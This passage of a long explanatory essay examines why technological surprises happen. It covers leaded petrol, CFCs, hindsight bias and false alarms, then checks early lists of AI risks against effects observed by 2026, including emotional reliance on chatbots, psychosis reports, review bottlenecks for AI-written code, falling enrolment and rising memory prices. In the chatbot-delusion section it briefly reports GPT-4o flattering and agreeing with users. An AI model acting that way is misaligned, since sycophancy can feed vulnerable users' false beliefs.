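A reply published in 2025, *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, adds that moral concepts also influence this change. Its examples include "brain death" and "reproductive autonomy", whose moral implications became clear only as people worked out how to use new medical technologies. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) argue that technologies are morally disruptive partly because of uncertainty about what is right, and their cases include the pill and brain death. Both points make a complete list of social effects harder to write. Before ventilators, a forecaster could have predicted that machines would keep bodies breathing, but would have had no settled term for the patients whose treatment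 doctors and families later argued about.

### Google Glass and the meaning of privacy

It might be possible to observe values changing early on, while a technology is still easy to alter. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, tried this with Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a small screen and a camera, which Google began selling to selected users in 2013. They studied how people used the idea of privacy in online discussions of Glass, rather than counting violations of a fixed definition, and found that people were giving privacy new meanings in response to the device.

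People often think of privacy as control over their home, letters and personal records. Glass put a camera at eye level that might or might not be recording, which raised the question of whether someone in a café is entitled to go unrecorded. "Glass will reduce privacy" would therefore have been an ambiguous entry on a list of effects, because the device was changing what people meant by "privacy".

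Kudina and Verbeek call their form of anticipation modest. It has to be, because people who join online discussions are not typical of the public, and what they write may differ from how they behave when someone wearing a camera sits opposite them. Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in 2015, so nobody found out whether these ideas of privacy would have lasted if millions of people had worn it.

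### How stable are values?

Van de Poel describes three theories that leave much less room for technology to change values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz holds that all humans share ten basic values, so only their relative importance can change. Geert Hofstede thought that cultural values typically take 50 to 100 years to change, unless something extreme happens. Ronald Inglehart argued that people form their values before adulthood and mostly keep them, so a society's values change as one generation replaces another.

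If Inglehart is right, the problem grows with the length of the forecast. When adult life lasts about 60 years, new adults replace roughly a sixth of the adult population in ten years and half of it in thirty. A ten-year forecast could then use today's values with little error, but a thirty-year one could not. Other studies have found values changing faster, for example during the Covid pandemic, so the evidence is mixed. Schwartz's theory is less reassuring than it seems, because a change in the relative importance of values was enough to turn the street cameras from harmful to beneficial.

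Changing values also make it harder to build machines that act on human values. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) lists them among four reasons why nobody can fully align autonomous robots with human values. Engineers could reduce this problem by updating the robots periodically. But if the robots had influenced what people valued, the engineers would be updating them to match values the robots had helped create.

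### Does later approval show that a change was good?

Most people in the Netherlands now accept sex outside marriage, but their approval alone does not prove that the change was an improvement. The residents who stopped minding the street cameras would report the same approval in a survey whether they had learnt that their fears were exaggerated or had given up on something valuable that they could no longer have.

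van de Poel separates explaining a change in values from judging it. The same explanation of the pill's influence is compatible with calling the result moral progress, moral decline or neither. He doubts that the pill changed what is morally acceptable, as opposed to what people believe is acceptable. Danaher and Sætra likewise limit their six mechanisms to people's beliefs and habits and take no position on whether moral truth can change.

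Later opinions can still carry weight. Van de Poel suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good, which people can have good reason to revise when they gain new information or experience. Many people now disapprove of frequent long-haul flights because they have learnt how the flights affect the climate, which is a better reason than having got used to something. A forecaster who expects people to approve of a technology later should therefore say what those people will have learnt by then. If they will have learnt nothing new, their expected approval is a weak reason to go ahead.

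### Nordmann's objection

In his 2007 article *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised ethicists for treating imagined futures as if they were real. Typically, a writer starts by claiming that if brain implants could greatly improve memory, society would face a certain problem, and ends by discussing how to solve it, having dropped the "if". Nordmann thought this wasted scarce ethical attention on machines that might never exist, while existing ones went unexamined. Forecasts of changing values are especially open to this criticism because, like Ogburn's forecast about aeroplanes and births, they depend on several uncertain steps. The device must arrive, spread widely and then change a particular norm.

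The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that people should focus on whatever is most valuable, even if it is speculative, and that refusing to discuss speculative cases would leave new science without ethical guidance. A small chance of grave and lasting harm may deserve more thought than a certain but trivial harm. Swierstra and his colleagues propose a more practical approach of writing several scenarios of how a technology and people's morals might change together, and discussing them without predicting that any one will happen.

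Nordmann was right that forecasts can lose their "if", but a writer can avoid that mistake by keeping the condition in the forecast and estimating roughly how likely it is. His complaint about wasted attention applies more to stories about distant inventions than to the study of Google Glass, where people were reacting to a device that already existed.

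## Were past surprises unforeseeable, or only unforeseen?

Some of the best-known technological surprises did not surprise everybody. Where experts had predicted a harm and the people in charge ignored them, a longer list of effects would have made little difference. This is a serious objection to blaming surprises on the limits of foresight, and answering it depends on what people knew at the time.

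The American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why actions have results that nobody expected in his 1936 paper *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He gave five causes:

1. People are ignorant. The most obvious limit, he wrote in a passage that Chopra quotes in *Robert Merton On The Importance Of Knowledge For Analyzing Social Actions*, is "the existing state of knowledge".
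2. They make errors, for example by assuming that what worked last time will work again.
3. They want the immediate result so much that they do not consider any others.
4. Their basic values require an action, so they do not ask what will follow from it. Merton's example was the Protestant duty to work hard and live simply, which made people rich and so weakened the habit of living simply.
5. A public prediction changes what happens. Merton thought that Marx's forecast of growing poverty had encouraged workers to organise, which helped to prevent it.

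Only the first cause is a plain lack of knowledge. People set on a quick result, or on doing their duty, may have the relevant facts and never consider them.

Merton also warned against saying, after a surprise, that we could have foreseen it "if we had known enough". Here "enough" just means "enough to foresee it", so the statement is a tautology, true of any surprise. It is more useful to ask who knew what on the day of the decision, and how much time and effort it would have taken to find out the rest. Merton thought it was often reasonable to act without finding out, because both are scarce.

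Frank de Zwart, a Dutch political scientist, argues in *Unintended but not unanticipated consequences* (2015) that later scholars confused matters by replacing Merton's word "unanticipated" with "unintended". The change hides effects that people expected, did not want and accepted anyway, such as road injuries. Calling these effects unintended is accurate, but it can suggest that nobody chose to accept them.

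Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, developed two chemicals for commercial use within about ten years. Both led to surprises, but the histories behind those surprises were very different.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, petrol ignited too early in a new high-performance General Motors engine, making it knock. Midgley found that tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. Lead was a well-known poison, and Needleman and Gee's 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describes warnings that began before the fuel went on sale.

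In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably stay close to the ground on busy streets and seriously threaten public health. Its head, the Surgeon General, asked the chairman of General Motors whether the company had considered that small daily doses of lead build up in the body. Midgley replied for the company that it had given the question "very serious consideration", although it had no experimental data. He expected the average street to contain too little lead to detect.

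In October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey plant that made the lead additive for petrol, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more had died at two other sites. The Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted there that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School, said that only long and careful study could justify calling the fuel safe. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, pointed out that officials might control conditions inside a factory but not across a whole country.

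Henderson's forecast was far more useful than most of Ogburn and Gilfillan's entries on radio. He named the harm and explained how it would come about and why nobody would stop it in time. By the mid-1930s, at least 70 percent of American petrol contained lead.

The warnings failed partly because the companies persuaded others that the critics had to prove the fuel dangerous. The benefits were immediate and easy to measure, but nobody had good data on harm to the public. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health, who was also a paid consultant to the company that sold the additive, argued that 27 months of sales should have been long enough for any poisonings to appear. This was a poor test because the poison acts slowly. A week before the conference, he had written privately that he agreed with a scientist who wanted to stop the public using lead, but feared that "human progress cannot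 go on under such restrictions". In Merton's terms, interests and values mattered at least as much as ignorance.

A committee of scientists then studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers over seven months. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use and longer exposure might lead to a different result, and urged the government to continue the research. The Public Health Service never did, and for the next 40 years General Motors and the additive's maker paid for all the studies. Their leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, found lead even in farmers in a remote Mexican village, and concluded that such amounts were natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this reasoning. His team found that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors, so Kehoe's supposedly unexposed farmers were contaminated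 too.

None of the 1925 warnings that Needleman and Gee quote predicted that lead would lower children's intelligence even in amounts too small to cause symptoms, which now seems its worst effect. Researchers established this only from the 1970s onward. But officials did not need to know it to keep leaded petrol off the market until someone had tested it properly. Midgley himself had promoted blends of petrol and alcohol in 1921 as another way to stop engine knock, though alcohol was expensive.

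Herbert Needleman did some of the research on children and fought the industry over it, so this history is not neutral. But Henderson's prediction is in the published record of the conference, so the evidence for it does not depend on anyone's later account.

### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are simple compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. A Belgian chemist first made one in 1891, but they had no commercial use until Midgley's team developed them as refrigerants around 1930. *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Schummer, 2020) explains why they seemed so safe. Earlier refrigerants could poison people, burn or explode if they leaked, whereas CFCs were non-toxic, did not burn and hardly reacted with anything. Manufacturers later also used them in spray cans and foam, and output of the two main kinds rose from about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 to more than 800,000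 in 1974.

The harm came from the same stability. Because almost nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) can then destroy ozone (O₃), the gas that shields living things from the most damaging ultraviolet light that reaches the stratosphere:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

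The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, which can go on to destroy more ozone.

Nobody could have worked out in 1930 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. The basic theory of how ozone forms and breaks down dates from that year, and chemists had not yet learnt which substances might speed up its destruction. They also had no instrument that could detect CFCs in ordinary air. James Lovelock later invented one, and in 1971 he found CFCs in the air all the way to the Antarctic. He was using them to trace how air moves between the hemispheres and did not know they were dangerous.

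In 1973 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists with no particular background in meteorology, began investigating what became of CFCs. They finished in four months without doing an experiment, because other scientists had already published all the data they needed. Their theory that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer appeared in 1974. So the effect had been foreseeable for some time before anyone foresaw it, though it is hard to say how long. An effect can be unforeseeable when a product is launched and become foreseeable while people are still buying it.

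Even this forecast was incomplete. Molina and Rowland left out reactions on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere because too little was known about them. Those reactions turned out to cause the ozone hole, a loss of up to half the ozone over Antarctica each spring. A British team led by Farman announced the hole in 1985. A NASA satellite had been recording the low values for years, but its operators seem to have taken them for measurement errors. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman credited "good fortune rather than good judgement" for the prospect of an end to the danger.

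| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First sold | 1923 | Early 1930s |
| First clear warning of the harm | 1922 | 1974 |
| Basis of the warning | A known poison that builds up in the body | A new theory built from published data |
| First lasting US restrictions | 1973 | 1978 |
| Time from warning to restrictions | About 50 years | About 4 years |

For about forty years, people failed to foresee that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. They responded fairly quickly once warned, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. The warning about leaded petrol came in time, but the response took half a century.

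The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001) argues that there was reason to be cautious about CFCs even before anyone knew they endangered the ozone layer. They were artificial, lasted a long time and spread everywhere, so any problem they caused would take many years to go away. That is true, but in 1930 the alternative was a refrigerator whose coolant might poison its owners. A rule restricting long-lasting chemicals would have made more sense for spray cans, which release all their gas into the air and could be replaced safely by hand pumps.

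In 1930, predicting that CFCs would damage the ozone layer would have required discoveries nobody had yet made. There were no warnings at the time, so the objection that people ignored them does not apply.

### The other "Late lessons" cases

*Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee et al., 2001) collects histories of 14 hazards, including CFCs, asbestos and mad cow disease. In many cases, somebody had adequate information well before regulators took decisive action. In the preface, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, then head of the European Environment Agency, wrote that a lack of political will seemed to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.

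Jiménez Beltrán also wrote that asbestos took "us" by surprise, but dated the first clear warning about it to 1898. Both statements can be true if the decisions were made by people who didn't know what others knew. The European Environment Agency calls this "institutional ignorance", as opposed to "societal ignorance", where nobody knows. MTBE, a petrol additive that helped to replace lead, is an example of institutional ignorance. The specialists who assessed it knew about engines and air pollution, but largely disregarded other people's knowledge that it persisted in groundwater and made the water taste and smell bad.

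The 14 cases cannot show how often surprises could have been avoided. The editors chose hazards that had turned out to be real and asked each author to find the first credible warning. A sample of all new chemicals would include many harmless ones, and some of those probably attracted warnings too.

### Why surprises look obvious afterwards

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975, in a paper reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. In one experiment, students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group did not learn the result. The other four each read that a different outcome had happened, so at least three groups had false information.

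| Outcome | Average estimate with no result given | Average estimate when told that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff found that telling people an outcome had happened raised the probability they gave it by 15 to 23 percentage points, whichever outcome they were told. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the result, and they could not fully do so. In a third, people also overestimated what others would have known.

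Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. The evidence for hindsight bias in general is better. In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of it and found a modest average effect.

Henderson did give his warning in 1925, but hindsight affects how convincing it seems now. A modern reader picks out his speech because its prediction came true, whereas an official at the conference also heard nine industry representatives say there was no evidence of risk to the public. Hindsight can also make Molina and Rowland's four months of work on CFCs look like something any competent chemist should have done years earlier.

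### How many warnings were false?

An official in 1925 would also have wanted to know how often such warnings proved right. Suppose 10 warnings from one decade were later confirmed. If experts had issued 20 warnings in all, half of them were right, and ignoring them was reckless. If they had issued 500, only 2 percent were right. A historian who studies only the 10 confirmed warnings cannot tell whether experts issued 20 or 500.

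Nobody seems to have made that count for the 1920s. The closest attempt, which covers later regulation, is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation, and counted one as a false alarm only if a government had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk was not real. Only four cases met both conditions: a feared swine flu epidemic in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled.

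Hansen and Tickner's count of four false alarms in 88 cases leaves out alarms that led to no regulation, such as the claims that coffee causes pancreatic cancer and that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Requiring strong proof of safety before calling an alarm false also keeps the count low, since such proof is hard to get. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study used questionable criteria and called some highly uncertain risks "real". A false alarm can also do harm, as when the American response to the feared swine flu epidemic caused some deaths.

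The warnings about lead were better supported than a typical scare, because lead was a known poison that builds up in the body and workers had already died making the additive. The European Environment Agency found that obvious short-term harm had come before hidden long-term harm in several of the cases it studied, including asbestos and benzene. CFCs did long-term harm without any such early sign, so the absence of early injuries is poor evidence of safety.

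### Hirschman's charge

Arguments about unexpected effects can also serve a political purpose. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman described three arguments that opponents of reform had used for two centuries, against the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state. They said a reform would make the problem worse (perversity), change nothing (futility), or endanger some earlier achievement (jeopardy). He noted that the first two contradict each other, since a society can't both resist all change and overreact to it. He accepted that perverse effects happen, but thought that people claimed them far more often than the evidence justified, and that these people forgot unintended effects can also be welcome.

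When the US government moved to reduce lead in petrol in 1973, it estimated that the change would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day. The leaded petrol industry said in an advertisement that it would waste a million barrels a day, more than thirty times as much.

But a common argument can still be right in a particular case. MTBE did pollute groundwater after regulators restricted lead, and someone who had raised that possibility would have been worth listening to. Hirschman's charge is a good reason to ask anyone who predicts a perverse effect how it would happen and how large it would be. The charge also applies to vague appeals to the unknown. "We cannot foresee all the effects" is as true of banning a technology as of selling it, so on its own it favours neither side. Hirschman later came to think that reformers had similar habits of argument, such as insisting that disaster would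 follow if nobody acted.

### Sorting surprises by what would have prevented them

The two chemicals, the "Late lessons" cases and the music experiment by Salganik and colleagues suggest five kinds of surprise, each with a different remedy.

| Situation when people decided | Example | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody had warned the people deciding | Leaded petrol in 1925 | Making the seller show that the product is safe, and paying for independent research |
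| Experts knew, but the people deciding did not take in what they knew | MTBE in groundwater | Consulting specialists from other fields |
| Nobody had seen the danger, but existing facts or an affordable test would have revealed it | CFCs shortly before 1974 | Paying someone to put the facts together or run the test |
| Nobody could have known | CFCs around 1930 | No forecast, only monitoring and a way to withdraw the product |
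| People knew the possible outcomes, but chance decided between them | Which song became a hit | Preparing for several outcomes |

Hindsight can lead people to place cases too high in this table, because a danger that is understood now looks like one that people should have seen. A fair way to place a case is to require evidence from before the decision. Either of the first two rows requires a document in which somebody stated the danger or the facts that made it plain. The third requires evidence that the necessary facts were in print or that a suitable test existed.

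People can sometimes avoid an unforeseeable harm by acting for an unrelated reason. Doctors gave pregnant women DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. Years later, some of the women's daughters developed a rare vaginal cancer, which the European Environment Agency describes as a complete surprise. But trials published in 1953 had already shown that the drug did not prevent miscarriages in certain groups of mothers. If doctors had stopped prescribing it to those women because it did not work, they would have prevented some of the cancers.

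## What have lists of AI's effects caught and missed?

Researchers began publishing lists of what modern AI might do to society before most people had used it. Each list has a publication date, so readers don't have to rely on memory to know what people expected. Three of the best known appeared in 2018, 2019 and 2021, and by late 2026 enough had happened to check them.

### Three early lists

In February 2017, experts on AI, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism met at Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to do harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) presents the conclusions. It covers only technologies that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, and it groups the threats under digital, physical and political security.

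Many entries on Brundage and colleagues' list were specific. Criminals are more likely to trick someone into giving up a password if they write a message for that person, but this used to take a lot of work. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to do the work, so that criminals could send tailored messages in bulk. They also expected people to impersonate others with artificial speech and to spread manipulated videos. All of this has happened. In 2024, for example, Hong Kong police reported that an employee of a multinational company had paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of colleagues. The list also included attacks by swarms of thousands of micro-drones, but none had happened by 2023, the end of the five years it covered.

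Brundage and colleagues left out mass unemployment and other "second- or third-order effects", along with the danger that AI developers racing one another would neglect safety. They called these threats real and urgent but outside their scope. Leaving them out kept the project manageable but removed most of the indirect effects, which Ogburn thought were larger than the direct ones.

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that can write because it has learnt from a large body of text to predict the next word. OpenAI at first released only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI learnt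 in the nine months before it released the largest. Its staff watched forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. They saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, though less by mid-May, and no large-scale misuse. They acknowledged that they might have missed activity by governments or sophisticated criminals. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI later gave GPT-2 as an example of treating a system with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power.

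Solaiman and colleagues thought GPT-2 was still too awkward for unskilled people to misuse, but they correctly predicted that somebody would eventually offer a public service for producing text at scale. They called this a substantial threat and said its timing was hard to predict. OpenAI itself opened such a service in June 2020. The researchers also listed beneficial uses of GPT-2, including chatbots and software that completes a programmer's code. Both uses later had side effects that the researchers did not mention.

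In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, gave a much broader list of 21 risks in six areas, from discrimination and false information to lost jobs and energy use. They illustrated most of the risks with invented conversations and marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". They also considered some indirect effects. They noted that if training a model took less energy, developers might train bigger models and use as much energy as before, which is the rebound effect that Jevons described for coal.

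They worked from autumn 2020 to summer 2021 and said they had probably missed risks that only time would reveal. They also left out abilities that seemed several years away, risks that depend on a specific application, and the supply chains of the hardware that language models run on.

### How misuse differed from what OpenAI expected

By 2022, OpenAI had spent two years running a public service that gave developers access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had worried most about political influence operations, but the misuse it found was much more varied. Some people were sending spam for dubious medical products, and others were acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not anticipated these uses or not expected them to be so common.

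Solaiman and colleagues had already reported in 2019 that people were discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing. On spam, OpenAI mainly erred in how it ranked the dangers, and such an error is easy to overlook when checking whether a list contains an item.

The ranking affected OpenAI's safeguards. The company had first designed its rules and detection systems to catch misleading political content and malicious code. It also limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once, because people running earlier influence operations had written long articles by hand. A pilot study then found that these limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading content were the greater danger.

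Some of the surprises were welcome. To reduce spam, OpenAI had limited how fast customers could use the service, and the limits also helped customers control their spending. Researchers had developed the InstructGPT models, which follow a user's instructions more closely, as part of their work on long-term safety, and customers overwhelmingly preferred them to the ordinary models. That work also helped create ChatGPT, one of the most widely used products in the world, which OpenAI released about nine months after this review and trained with a very similar method.

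OpenAI was judging its own record and could count only the misuse it detected. Well-run influence operations try to avoid detection, while spammers may not bother. The review is therefore better evidence that unexpected misuse was common than that expected misuse was rare.

### Four effects observed by late 2026

Four later effects show how much the early lists covered. People noticed these effects and thought them important, so they are not a random sample and do not give a success rate for the lists. The table splits the effects of chatbots on their users into two because the lists covered only one of them.

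| Effect | Was it on the early lists? | How firmly is AI shown to be the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on chatbots | Named in 2021, though mainly as misplaced trust | The reliance is real, but its effect on loneliness is unclear |
| Delusions reported among chatbot users | Absent; first named in 2023 | Doctors report a link but have not established a cause |
| AI-written code outrunning review and release | Covered only by a broad category | Fairly firmly for the extra code, less so for the bottleneck |
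| Falling US computer-science enrolment | Covered only by a broad category | Plausible, but nobody has separated AI from other causes |
| Higher prices for memory chips | Absent | Firmly as a main cause, though its exact share is uncertain |

**Emotional reliance.** Weidinger and colleagues warned that people who think of a chatbot as human-like may rely on it too much. In their invented example, an anxious user asks for therapy or a friend, and the chatbot replies that it is a fully qualified therapist. They also foresaw companion programs. Their main worries were that users would overestimate a chatbot's abilities or tell it their secrets, and they said much less about users becoming attached to it.

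The effects of such attachment are harder to show. For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to chat with Replika, a companion program, or to play word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people took part for 21 days, and chatting had no overall effect on their loneliness or relationships. People who wanted company more saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it affected their dealings with other people more. This second result is only a correlation, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to see a program as human. Three weeks of chatting for a study may also differ greatly from a year of chatting by choice. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that people who depend emotionally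 on chatbots tend to have more symptoms of poor mental health, but unhappy people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot.

None of the three lists has an entry for delusions. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested the danger in an editorial in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, he argued that the conversations feel real and that users' poor understanding of the technology leaves room for paranoia. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots and risk of delusions* reports that the idea began as a "gut feeling" after Østergaard tried the chatbots.

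Østergaard needed only a knowledge of psychosis and some time with the product. Weidinger and colleagues said they had drawn on fields including linguistics, AI ethics, and race and gender studies, but did not mention psychiatry. This looks like the "institutional ignorance" that the European Environment Agency found in the case of MTBE, although a psychiatrist in 2021 could have tried only much weaker chatbots.

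Doctors have since reported cases of psychosis linked to chatbots. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a medical centre in Tennessee. They looked for patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, and found 28 whose chatbot use had apparently made their symptoms worse. That is about 1 in 7,700. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them, and to have set off new symptoms in only 3, who had previously been healthy.

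Of the 28 cases, 24 came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering and agreeing with its users. That period is a little over half of the time the study covers, so it would have had about 16 cases if they were spread evenly. But more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors may have become more likely to ask about them. Bergson and colleagues say their study cannot establish the cause. It could also have missed many cases, because doctors do not always ask about chatbots or write down the answer.

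Bergson and colleagues also cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.07 percent of its users in a given week show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at about that time, so this would be about 560,000 people. But many people would have such an emergency in any week without chatbots, and the estimate does not show how many additional emergencies chatbots cause.

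*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when a vulnerable person uses a chatbot heavily, the chatbot's flattery and false statements feed the person's mistaken beliefs. This is plausible, but the scoping review found only seven articles on the subject, six of them conceptual. Østergaard is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but says that this opinion matters little until researchers have tested it.

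Everyone who made these lists foresaw that AI might write code. Solaiman and colleagues counted it as a benefit, while Weidinger and colleagues worried about programmers' jobs and malicious software. Weidinger and colleagues also expected coding tools to need "less and less human curation". They did not foresee that programmers might produce code faster than their colleagues could check it. They came closest when they wrote that people who work with language models may spend more of their time on monotonous checking, at a faster pace, but their example was customer service.

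*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output using AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra code does not seem to have been obviously worse. Some of the increase may be due to the order itself, since a developer under pressure can split one large change into two.

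The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. On those figures, each release took up to about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8/1.3). Downloads did not keep pace with coding activity either. An official who had read only the first figure would have expected far more new software than appeared. Possible explanations for the gap include slow review, more code that developers never meant to release, and a shortage of ideas that customers want.

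**Enrolment.** In October 2026 the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects data from American colleges, reported that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science had fallen by more than 12 percent in a year and by 18 percent over two years. This implies a fall of about 7 percent in the first year, so the decline sped up. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so the cause must be specific to the subject.

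Weidinger and colleagues listed the loss of programming jobs, but not how students would respond to it. Students choose a subject based on the jobs they expect to find several years later, so a forecast that AI will replace programmers could reduce enrolment in programming courses even if it proved false. If enough students stay away, programmers may later be scarce, partly because of the forecast that they would not be needed.

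Press reports blame the fall in enrolment on AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs. That is probably part of the reason, but technology companies had also been laying people off since 2022, after hiring heavily during the pandemic, partly because borrowing had become more expensive. Graduate enrolment fell even more, by 27 percent over two years, but many graduate students in the subject come from abroad and need visas. A survey asking students why they chose another subject would help, though they may not know how much the news about AI influenced them.

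**Memory chips.** AI data centres use large amounts of memory, much of it made in the same factories as the memory for phones and laptops. When manufacturers shift capacity to AI, ordinary memory becomes scarcer. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Samsung had raised some of its memory prices by up to 60 percent since September. The next month another manufacturer, Micron, announced that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers, citing demand from AI data centres. The evidence that AI was a main cause is strong, because the sellers themselves explained their decisions. How much AI contributed is less certain, because memory prices have always risen and fallen in cycles, and manufacturers had cut production during a slump in 2023.

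People who never use AI may pay more for a phone as a result, so this is an indirect effect in the strict sense. None of the three lists included it. Weidinger and colleagues had an entry about people who could not benefit from language models because they lacked the hardware, but they did not mention that language models could make hardware more expensive. The effect was not hard to foresee. Cryptocurrency miners had made graphics cards scarce and expensive in 2017 and were doing so again in 2021. An economist asked about a large new source of demand for computer parts would probably have thought of higher prices within minutes.

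### The AI Risk Repository

A much longer list might fill these gaps. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out to combine all the general lists of AI risks into one database, which they have kept updating. They searched for documents that classify AI risks across many industries and countries, and found 17,288 records. Software that learnt from their early choices helped them decide which to read and when to stop. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43, then added 31 of the others that experts suggested, making 74 in all.

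Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 entries from these documents, keeping the original wording where possible. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* explains that each entry in the database is linked to its source, with quotations and page numbers. Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries by cause, and also by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. For the subject headings, they started with the list by Weidinger and colleagues and changed it until it fitted the entries.

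The documents covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range from 1 to 20. Only 3 percent mentioned the welfare of AI systems, and only 7 percent mentioned risks from AI systems interacting with one another. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, said in 2024 that even the most thorough document in the first version missed about 30 percent of the risks. A company that adopts a single published list may therefore overlook many risks that others have already listed.

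These percentages compare each document with the combined list, so they can't measure what all 74 documents missed. If there were actually 48 subdomains, the average document would cover a sixth of them instead of a third, but we couldn't tell this from the database.

The database has also kept growing. The first version had a little over 700 entries, and according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), it had passed 1,600 entries from 65 documents before the latest additions. Over the same period, the number of subdomains rose only from 23 to 24. Researchers may have found nearly all the kinds of risk and now be repeating one another, or the headings may be broad enough to fit almost anything, as "Miscellaneous" was for radio. Both are probably true to some extent, since many of the 1,725 entries overlap.

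The headings are broad enough that they could cover several of the observed effects. One subdomain explicitly names emotional dependence on AI. Delusions could go under false information, which can lead users to hold inaccurate beliefs. The enrolment figures might fit under the falling value of human skills, and the burden on code reviewers under declining job quality. None of the 24 descriptions mentions rising prices.

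Slattery and colleagues say the database does not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks affect one another. It also leaves out documents that discuss AI's impacts without naming specific risks, and documents about a single industry. A planner can use it to see which subjects to consider, but would still have to find out which of the 1,725 entries matter and what happens when several occur together.

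### How to estimate what is missing

Nobody can tell from a single list how many effects it is missing, but comparing two lists can give an estimate. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some fish in a pond, mark them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and count the marked fish in it. If half of the marked fish turn up, the second catch probably contains about half of all the fish in the pond.

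Suppose two teams separately list the important effects of a technology. The first finds 40 and the second finds 50, with 20 in common. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, so it seems to find about half of the effects there are. Its 50 effects are then about half of the total:

estimated total = (40 × 50)/20 = 100

The joint list has 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 effects, so it lacks about 30.

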